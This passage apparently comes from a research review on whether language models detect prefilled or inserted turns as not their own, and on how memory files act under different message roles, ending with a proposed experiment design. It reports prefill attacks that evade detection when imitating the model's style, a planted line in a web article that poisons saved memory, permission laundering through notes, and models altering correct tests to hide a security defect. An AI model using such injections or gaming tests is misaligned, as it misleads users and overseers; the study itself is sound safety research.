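$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

With no false alarms, the three results are $(0.34 + 1)/2 = 67\%$, $(0.35 + 1)/2 = 67.5\%$ and $(0.09 + 1)/2 = 54.5\%$, which gives the reported range of 55 to 68%.

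Opus 4.5 was correct every time it answered "not me", although its score of 55% was only slightly above the 50% that a model would get by always answering "me". Its "me" answers were less reliable. If half of all past turns were inserted, a turn that Opus 4.5 accepted as its own would have a 48% chance of being an insertion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the reasoning prefills and 66% of the direct answers, with false-alarm rates of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of either. Each model had its own set of questions, so these comparisons are rough.

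The rates also depend on how the researchers asked. In a separate comparison using reasoning prefills, letting Opus 4.5 reason before it answered raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%. For past turns, either reasoning or a detailed description of prefilling raised accuracy from near chance to about 70%. Not mentioning a prefill attack lowered accuracy in every case. The 9 to 35% range is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what Opus 4.5 can do.

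Past turns are the most relevant of the three for Anthropic's current models, which reject prefilled replies but accept invented earlier turns. Opus 4.5 also detected past turns the least.

### Noticing an insertion and resisting it

A model can notice that text was inserted and still go along with it, or abandon the inserted position while still claiming to have written it, and Opus 4.5 did both.

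| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

For direct answers, these figures imply that Opus 4.5 followed about 80% of the openings it detected and 82% of those it didn't, so noticing made little difference. Under the formula for safety tests, recognizing these openings would barely change the result. The model followed about 32% of the reasoning prefills it detected and 62% of those it didn't, but this doesn't show that noticing caused the resistance. The model was asked about insertion after it replied, so if it had just reversed itself in the reply, it had an extra clue.

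A model may resist a prefill without being aware of it. The model always chose the same option on these questions, so it could return to that option simply because it preferred it. In a further test, Opus 4.5 resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

The two measures diverged further on 331 questions about ethics and AI alignment. Resistance to reasoning prefills rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Opus 4.5 usually treated the inserted position as a leading question or its own mistake. In one case, the inserted turn condemned waking a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict but mistook the inserted turn for its own, writing, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

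### What gives an inserted text away

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted texts without changing the arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 35% to about 72%. Rewording made no difference to detection for Gemini 3 Flash, and it had little effect on resistance in any model. In the Claude models, arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, but the odds of detection by less than 2.

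So style mostly determines whether Claude identifies a text as not its own. Ye and colleagues similarly found that style could outweigh the marker in their role probes. Insertions that imitate the model's style well should therefore be harder to detect, and the results support this. When the researchers showed Opus 4.5 five of its ordinary replies before it wrote the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9% to 6, 0 and 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate on reasoning prefills fell from 89% to 4%.

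There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $p$ be the distribution of replies the model would give in a conversation, and $q$ the distribution of inserted ones. No method that sees only the tokens can do better than

$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(p, q)}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. As imitation improves, $q$ approaches $p$ and the best possible score approaches 50%. This limit applies to the model too, since it keeps no record of what it wrote.

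This is some evidence against the view that producing a text leaves its own trace. The same model wrote both the insertions that Opus 4.5 disowned and the closer imitations that it accepted as its own. The difference was how well the text fitted the way Opus 4.5 normally answers such questions.

Some models accepted almost any inserted text as their own. The researchers rewrote the insertions as pirate talk, all capitals and cutesy internet slang. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 to 93% of them. DeepSeek V3 never denied writing the pirate talk or the capitals, and denied writing only 7.5% of the slang. Either DeepSeek V3 gives the assistant marker more weight than even absurd style, or it answers "me" to this question by default. Asking it the same question about text in a user message would help distinguish these explanations.

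When Opus 4.5 reasoned about its verdict on direct answers, it cited an unfamiliar voice in 77% of cases and unlikely content, such as claims to have tasted a snack, in 57%. For past turns, it cited voice in 69% and a contradiction with its later answer in 50%. For reasoning prefills, it cited odd structure in 97%, chiefly the visible thinking tag. That explanation is doubtful because the genuine replies printed in the paper for this condition contain the same tag, and Opus 4.5 didn't disown genuine replies in the main test. The clues it cited may partly be explanations it produced after reaching its verdict.

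### Agent transcripts

Short questions about preferences are unlike the long histories in safety tests, so the researchers also used agent transcripts. In one set, where the earlier assistant turns described seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 classified 88% of the histories as not its own.

The 88% doesn't give an accuracy, because the researchers had no examples of comparable misconduct that Opus 4.5 had committed itself. If it also disowned 88% of its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy would be 50%. It may simply deny anything a well-behaved assistant wouldn't do.

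The test used 17,835 harmless transcripts, some written by the model under test and some by other models. They included coding runs on SWE-bench, and agent tasks and ordinary chats generated with Petri, an auditing tool in which another model leads the conversation. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own coding runs from other models' fairly well but was near chance on chats. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. Results also changed with the wording of the question.

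Part of this apparent skill came from clues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to label a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 labeled nearly every coding run as not its own, including most of the successful runs it had produced. Inspect, the software that ran the tests, had also added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign of another author, and removing them changed the results substantially.

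A more controlled test used 2,772 items built from two public collections of conversations, published in 2022 and 2023. The researchers replaced some assistant turns with text from another source and asked 14 models to identify the replacements. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the collections predate Opus 4.6, so it hadn't written the original turns either. The test therefore measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't belong in a conversation, which is a different skill from recognizing its own turns.

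When models were asked only to continue these conversations, they almost never remarked on a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same team, also described models' ability to tell prefilled turns from their own as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. Safety testers therefore can't conclude that a model accepts the conversation history just because it doesn't comment on it.

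### A word the model disowns

A model could also check a turn against what it had been about to say, because its hidden states contain information about a reply's likely content before the reply starts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude uses this information.

In Lindsey's experiment, the user shows Claude a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey prefills Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually answers that it was an accident.

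Lindsey next changed what Claude had apparently been thinking beforehand. He recorded its hidden state just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. He added the difference to the hidden states at the sentence before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

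The marker, the wording and the order of the messages were the same in both versions, so none of them can explain the change. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and used two controls. The first added the vector for a different word, to check that not just any disturbance would produce the effect. The second added the right vector only at the follow-up question. This didn't produce a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the reply.

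Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The paper plots these success rates but doesn't state them as percentages. Its figure of about 20% is the rate at which the two Opus models detected and named an injected concept in a different experiment.

This suggests that some models check a turn against a prior intention as well as reading its marker. "Intention" here means the model's prediction of its own reply, which it computes from the user's message whether or not it goes on to write that reply. A model could therefore deny writing an unlikely word that it sampled, or accept as its own an inserted word that it would probably have chosen.

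### Comparing a reply with an earlier plan

G. and Lindsey ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and reported the probabilities. They asked the model to think of a food and explain its interest, but prefilled the reply with "Haggis is". They also told the model to finish its answer and then state whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

From eight subject areas, the researchers picked five where short prefills reliably triggered detection. In these five, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the model's stored computations for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

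The reverse also worked. When the model had chosen a topic freely, swapping in the computations from a request about a different topic could make it report a prefill that had never happened. The swap worked in all eight areas, though not at every point where it was tried.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs to report on it. The part of the swap related to surprise, the signal that affects how confidently a model reads familiar text, had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore react to unfamiliar text in one way and report on it in another, which would fit the gap between resistance and detection in Claude.

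But a request to describe haggis differs from a request to think of a food in its content as well as in the plan it produces. After the swap, the model may simply detect that "Haggis is" suits the question. This objection applies less to Lindsey's test, because he also checked that Claude could still repeat the original sentence. Neither experiment rules out that the model simply checks how likely the reply was, given what came before.

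Two related studies of injected concepts also suggest caution about calling this insight. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could notice a change in their processing but could not reliably identify it, and often named a common, concrete concept instead. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model that had read an explanation of how such detection might work detected an earlier injection in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false alarms. Without such an explanation, the injection had a negligible effect on its answers.

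### Self-reports after a harmful prefill

Lindsey's follow-up question gives less reassuring results when the prefill is an attack. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled ten open-weight models' replies to harmful requests with openings that encouraged compliance. They then asked each model whether it had meant its reply or said it by accident. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed on average to have meant 25.3% of the replies.

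The models disowned the other three quarters of the prefilled replies, but that doesn't show they recognized them as prefilled. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters disowned their ordinary replies about as often as the prefilled ones, or more often. Qwen3-14B distinguished the two kinds of reply best, but it still claimed 12.7% of the prefilled ones as its own.

The question of whether the model meant its reply is also ambiguous here, because the attacker wrote only the opening and the model wrote the rest of the harmful text. A model that answers "yes, I meant that" is wrong about the opening but arguably right about the rest. Asking about the two parts separately would show whether the model can tell where its own text begins.

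## Whether a memory file acts differently under different roles

A harness can load the same memory file as part of the system prompt, a user message, a tool result or an earlier assistant turn. If the wording stays the same, any difference in the model's behavior must come from the role marker or from something that changes along with it, such as position. Developers have to choose one of these options with little evidence about how the choice affects the model's behavior.

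### How memory reaches a model

Anthropic's Claude Code has two kinds of memory file. People write project instructions in CLAUDE.md, and Claude录 records what it learns while working on the project in MEMORY.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message right after the system prompt. It also loads the start of MEMORY.md in every session, but the documentation doesn't specify that text's role. Claude moves longer notes into topic files and opens them with its file tools when it needs them, so they arrive as tool results.

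Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads files called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins these files into one text, starting with the most general. A file for a particular directory overrides the general ones because it comes later in the prompt. The guide doesn't specify the role of the message that contains this text.

| Memory | Usual writer | How it reaches the model | Role |
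|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | People | Automatically, at the start of a session | User |
| MEMORY.md | Claude | Automatically, first 200 lines or 25 KB | Not stated |
| Claude Code's topic files | Claude | When Claude opens them | Tool result |
| Text added with Claude Code's system-prompt option | People | By hand, at every launch | System |
| AGENTS.md in Codex | People | Automatically, up to 32 KiB by default | Not stated |

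A Claude Code user could run a rough test of three roles by putting the same paragraph in CLAUDE.md, then in the system-prompt option, then in a topic file. But how the text is loaded can also change its content and its position in the conversation. Claude Code removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, but leaves them in when Claude opens the file with a tool. An Anthropic help page explains that CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories load only when Claude reads something there, which puts them later in the conversation.

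Claude usually writes MEMORY.md, but it is a plain text file that anyone with access to the computer can edit, so it may contain lines that Claude didn't write.

Studies of memory have also placed it in different roles. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write notes with Anthropic's memory tool, which lets a model read and write files across sessions. In later sessions they removed the tool and sent the note as a user message under the heading "Your memory (MEMORY.md)", so the user marker and the heading pointed to different authors. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) put memory in the system prompt, as a list of things the assistant remembers about the user. The two studies used different tasks and notes, so comparing them can't show what effect the role had.

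Even a direct comparison of loading methods can mix role with other factors. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the same rules in eight ways and counted how often they complied. A DeepSeek model followed one rule in all four runs under each of two harnesses, but in only one of four runs under a third. A gap that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The harnesses also had different editing formats. On another rule, the model's output complied, but the third harness couldn't use that output and the task failed.

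### A note compared with no note

A note's content can change a model's choices considerably. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness, and the model wrote a note about the conversation. In a new session, the user presented two poems, claimed to have written one, and asked which was better.

For one pair of poems, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the user's poem in none of 40 replies without memory and in 26 of 40 replies with notes. The 40 replies with notes seem to come from ten different notes, with four replies each. One note recorded that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling "picked apart", and with that note the model chose the user's poem all four times.

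Liang and colleagues picked this pair as an example, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Across 200 pairs in which the benchmark rated the user's poem as the weaker one, such notes raised the preference for it by 26 to 35 percentage points in each of five Claude models. Notes from users who had asked for strict criticism had the opposite effect, lowering Opus 4.7's preference for the user's poem from 55% to 24%, even though the user's poem was the stronger one in these pairs. Both kinds of notes arrived in the same role under the same heading, so their content must explain the opposite effects.

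Two other studies support this. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined which news outlets six models cited, with a memory about a houseplant as a control. The houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes, while relevant memories changed some of them by about 35 points relative to it. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), coding agents explored a simulated island for 30 hours and kept notes on what they learned. Deleting the notes on one technique made the agents worse at the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief from the notes improved their performance.

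None of this is evidence about role. Let $p_r$ be the rate at which a model follows a note under role $r$, and $p_0$ the rate of the same choice without a note. Liang and colleagues measured

$$p_{\text{user}} - p_0$$

but the effect of moving the note to the system prompt is

$$p_{\text{system}} - p_{\text{user}}$$

For the pair of poems, $p_0$ is 0% and $p_{\text{user}}$ is 65%. The rate with the same notes in the system prompt could be 30%, 65% or 95%, and the published result would be the same.

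Their results do show why a test of role must keep the wording fixed. They also gave models the raw transcript of an earlier session in place of the note. The session was a routine chore in which the user had told the model to stop asking for confirmation. In later high-stakes tasks from everyday life, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 0.4% of episodes with no memory, 34% with the transcript and 79% with its own note. The transcript and the note described the same events and were both in user messages, so the 45-percentage-point difference came from the rewriting. A researcher who rewrote a note to suit each role could easily mistake an effect like this for an effect of the role.

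### The same facts in the system prompt and the user prompt

The nearest study to a test of whether models treat remembered information differently under different roles is *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told six commercial models from 2024 about the user's identity, such as being a Christian or a trade union member, in either the system prompt or the user's message.

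In one experiment, each model described 50 demographic groups to users from each of those groups. A separate classifier scored how negative each description was. For a described group $j$, the measure of bias was the spread across audiences $i$:

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the negative sentiment when the model describes group $j$ to someone from group $i$. $B_j$ is zero if the model describes group $j$ in the same tone to everyone. The researchers averaged $B_j$ over the groups and subtracted the user-prompt average from the system-prompt average. The difference was positive for five of the six models and reached 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o-mini it was −0.003.

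They also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as allocating an organ for transplant. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only B and C changed order, and the other five pairs of cases kept theirs, which gives a rank correlation of $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. In five of the six models, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those with no stated identity than stating it in the user's message did.

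The wording changed along with the role, so these differences may not come from the role alone. The user version was "I am" followed by the identity. The system version began with "You are talking to" instead, and added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction should change its tone for different audiences, which is what the bias measure detects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexual people to a Christian in religious terms, it may just have been following the system prompt.

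The message boundaries also differed, with the user's statement of identity in the same message as the task and the system version in a separate message. To isolate the effect of the role, Neumann and colleagues would have needed to put the same sentence, such as "The user is a Christian", in its own message under both roles, with the extra instruction either always present or always absent.

Several experiments discussed earlier come close to testing this, but none puts the same memory text behind all four role markers. In WhoWins, Laddha and colleagues always present the saved note as user text, so they can't measure the effect of changing its role. Chen and colleagues moved a repeated claim between roles, but used the word "memory" only in system messages.

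### Claims that lose their source

A role marker on a memory file shows at most how the harness loaded the file. The facts in the file may have come from other sources, and models often omit where each fact came from when they summarize a session into notes.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact directly, for example that they lived in Seattle. In the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third-party report. Seven models then summarized the histories into memory, each using seven methods. If both histories produce the note "The user lives in Seattle", nothing in the note shows which history it came from, and a model in a later session might update the user's profile based on a third-party report.

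This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and the one exception kept none of the unconfirmed claims. On average, the models upgraded only 17.8% of the unconfirmed claims in this way, but they kept only 26.0% of them in memory. About two thirds of the claims they kept had lost the information that limited their use.

The loss is partly avoidable. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, they lost its source in 55.8% of cases. Also telling the models to record the speaker and whether the user had endorsed the claim reduced this to 9.9%, with almost no change in how many claims they kept.

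In Cahyono's study, the user asked for a summary of an online news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved it as the user's own preference for short answers without warnings, which the user had never expressed. Gemini's later answers missed an important fact 93% of the time and DeepSeek's 84%, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini suggested "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted line.

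The two models that always saved the line also saved it almost every time it came from a search tool. In those cases, the text entered the first session as tool output and returned in the second as part of the system prompt. The harness had moved it from the bottom of OpenAI's ranking of roles to the top, and nothing left in the note revealed the change.

Errors of this kind can build up as a model keeps revising its notes. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, gave models records of who could approve what in a company. In one case, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee, but a later amendment limited it to lunches. A purchasing database then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model copied this category into its memory as if it were a permission, and a second model approved an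 order for refreshments.

When one model wrote structured notes from the full history in one go, a second model using those notes took an unauthorized action on 0.8% of the requests it should have refused. The rate was 27.7% when the first model updated its notes bit by bit without rereading the older records. When the memory contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

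A model may write a note that contains a claim from a web page, and the harness may later load that note as a user message. The role marker then indicates the user and a label such as "your memory" indicates the model, but the claim came from the web page. Changing the role can't restore a source that the note has lost, so the harness has to record the source while it still has the conversation. Zhan and colleagues tested a version of this, in which a model picked out the message that supported each claim and software derived a label from that message's role. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the models completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

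### An experiment with four roles

To isolate the role's effect, an experiment would have to vary three things independently: the note's role, its author label, and whether the model reading it actually wrote it. Four roles, three labels (the assistant, the user or no one) and two kinds of writer make 24 conditions.

The strictest version of this test would need open-weight models, so that researchers control the token sequence. Every conversation would open with the same system message, a short user request, and a completed tool call with its result. The note would come next in its own message, followed by the user's task in another. Only the markers around the note would differ. Every condition includes the tool call because a tool result normally follows one, and a call that appeared only in the tool condition might itself affect the answer.

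Qwen 3.5's chat template accepts a system message only at the start, so only the other three roles could be tested on it at this position. All four could be tested on Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, with the developer role standing in for "system" on gpt-oss.

The tool condition also differs between formats. Moving a note from "user" to "tool" only adds tags in Qwen's templates, but it changes the role itself in gpt-oss. For Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant condition should be tested both with and without the empty reasoning block, because the model's self-index largely depends on that block.

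Tool definitions are another possible confound, as they were in Laddha and colleagues' tests of operator policies. Keeping the note out of the opening message avoids the problem, because that message contains the definitions. But many real systems put memory in the opening message, so a further condition should put the note there too, once with tools defined and once without.

The label "Saved by you" refers to the model in a user message, but seems to refer to the user in an assistant turn. Labels should therefore use names that keep their meaning in both roles, such as "Saved by the assistant" and "Saved by the user". The note itself should avoid "I" and "you" for the same reason.

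Notes by different models will differ in quality, and a model might follow its own notes more often just because it writes clearer ones. To correct for this, two models, $A$ and $B$, could each write notes after the same sessions and then read both sets. Let $p_A(b)$ be how often $A$ follows notes written by $B$, and so on. The average advantage of a model's own notes is

$$D = \frac{[p_A(a) - p_A(b)] + [p_B(b) - p_B(a)]}{2}$$

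If $A$'s notes are 10 points more persuasive to both readers, the first bracket is +10 and the second is −10, so $D$ is zero. If each model's own notes are 10 points more persuasive to it, $D$ is 10.

Text in someone else's voice may influence an agent less than text in its own. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested an agent that acted for Deutsche Bank in a simulation where a UBS trader asked it to help push prices. The researchers added Deutsche Bank's replies from the historical record, as if the agent were continuing that conversation. The agent went along with 12% of requests without these replies, and with 10%, 17% and 12% after one, 15 and 45 of them. By contrast, agreements in the agent's own voice made it more likely to go along later. The two kinds of text weren't matched for content, so the difference could have many causes.

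The main task could be a choice between two options, with a note that favors one of them. The note should sometimes be an instruction ("Choose the shorter summary") and sometimes a judgment ("The shorter summary is better"), because a role may change how much authority an instruction has without changing whether the model treats a judgment as its own. Each role should also be tested with an irrelevant note, like the one about the houseplant, because an extra assistant or system message might change the answers whatever it contains. The effect of the relevant note under role $r$ is the difference between the answers with that note and the answers with the irrelevant one under the same role.

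The researchers could use separate runs to ask the model who wrote the note, because asking in the same run might draw its attention to authorship and change its choice.

### How many replies the experiment needs

Small effects need a lot of data. For two groups of independent replies with rates near 50%, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

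where $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference between two roles | Replies per role |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 10 points | About 390 |
| 20 points | About 98 |

The replies for each role can be spread over the labels and writers. Each role appears in six of the 24 conditions, so about 262 replies per condition, or 1,570 per role, would be enough to detect an average role effect of 5 points. Comparing all six pairs of roles with a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the 1,570 to about 2,420. Detecting a 5-point difference in the role effect between writers would take about 3,140 replies for each combination of role and writer, because it is a difference between two differences.

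*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a smaller study can mislead. It tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helped it solve more tasks. With the reminder, the agent did 8.3 points better in the first 48 pairs of runs but 10.0 points worse in the next 50. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, and 19% of tasks changed outcome between identical runs.

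That study gave each task both with and without the reminder. Pairing of this kind can save data, depending on how often the two runs disagree. If they disagree on a share $q$ of tasks, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,q}{\delta^2}$$

With $q$ at 19%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 600 pairs. But if the model is equally likely to pick either option on every item, two independent replies disagree half the time. Then $q$ is 50%, $n$ is 1,570 again, and pairing doesn't reduce the sample size. Pairing helps more when the model reliably gives one answer on some items and the other answer on the rest, although a note is also less likely to change its answers on such items.

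Results based on only a few notes can be unreliable, even with many replies to each note. Liang and colleagues tested whether notes from harmless test repairs led models to alter correct tests so that the tests no longer caught a security defect. After 1, 5, 10 and 15 repair sessions, Opus 4.8 did this in 7%, 8%, 41% and 18% of episodes. Each figure is based on 600 episodes but only six notes, so one unusual note could change it a lot. The comparison between writers should therefore use dozens of notes from each model. The comparison between roles is less affected, because every note appears under every role.

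### What each view predicts

The main comparisons should separate the four views if position, wording and message boundaries really stay fixed.

| View | Same note under different roles | Model's own note compared with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is decisive | The assistant version differs from the other three | No difference under the same role |
| Style is decisive | Little difference if the note has a strong style | Disappears if the other model imitates the reader's style |
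| Order and boundaries are decisive | No difference | No difference |
| Real authorship matters | Largest change for the model's own notes | Remains even with a good imitation |

Under the marker view, the predictions differ for notes that state judgments and notes that give instructions. A model that treats assistant text as its own should agree more with a judgment in an assistant turn. An instruction in the same turn might have less influence, because OpenAI's Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority. If gpt-oss followed instructions most often in the developer role and agreed with judgments most often in the assistant role, that would suggest that the marker affects authority and ownership separately.

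The key test of the authorship view is whether a note's role matters more when the model reading the note also wrote it. Suppose that moving a note from a user message to an assistant turn raises agreement from 50% to 62% when the model wrote it, but only from 50% to 53% when another model did. The role effect is then 9 points larger for the model's own notes, which would resemble Khullar and colleagues' results for code. If a close imitation of the model's notes also produced the 12-point rise, style would be enough to explain the rise.

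Author labels could matter under any of the four views. Batra and colleagues' swap of ownership labels suggests that the label "Saved by the assistant" might make a judgment more persuasive even in a user message. If the label worked equally well under every role, a developer could use it to state who wrote the note and choose the role for other reasons. But a label like "Your memory" above a user message would do little if such labels worked only in assistant turns.

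The order view is the hardest to confirm because it predicts no change when only the role changes, and a small study would often find no significant difference even if the role mattered. With 98 replies per role and equal observed rates, the 95% interval for the difference between roles would run from about −14 to +14 points. With 1,570 replies per role, it would run from about −3.5 to +3.5, which would rule out any large role effect for those notes and models. The experiment should also include versions that put the note in the same message as the task or after it. If those changes moved the answers by 20 points or more while changing the role moved them by less than 4, the order view would have strong support.
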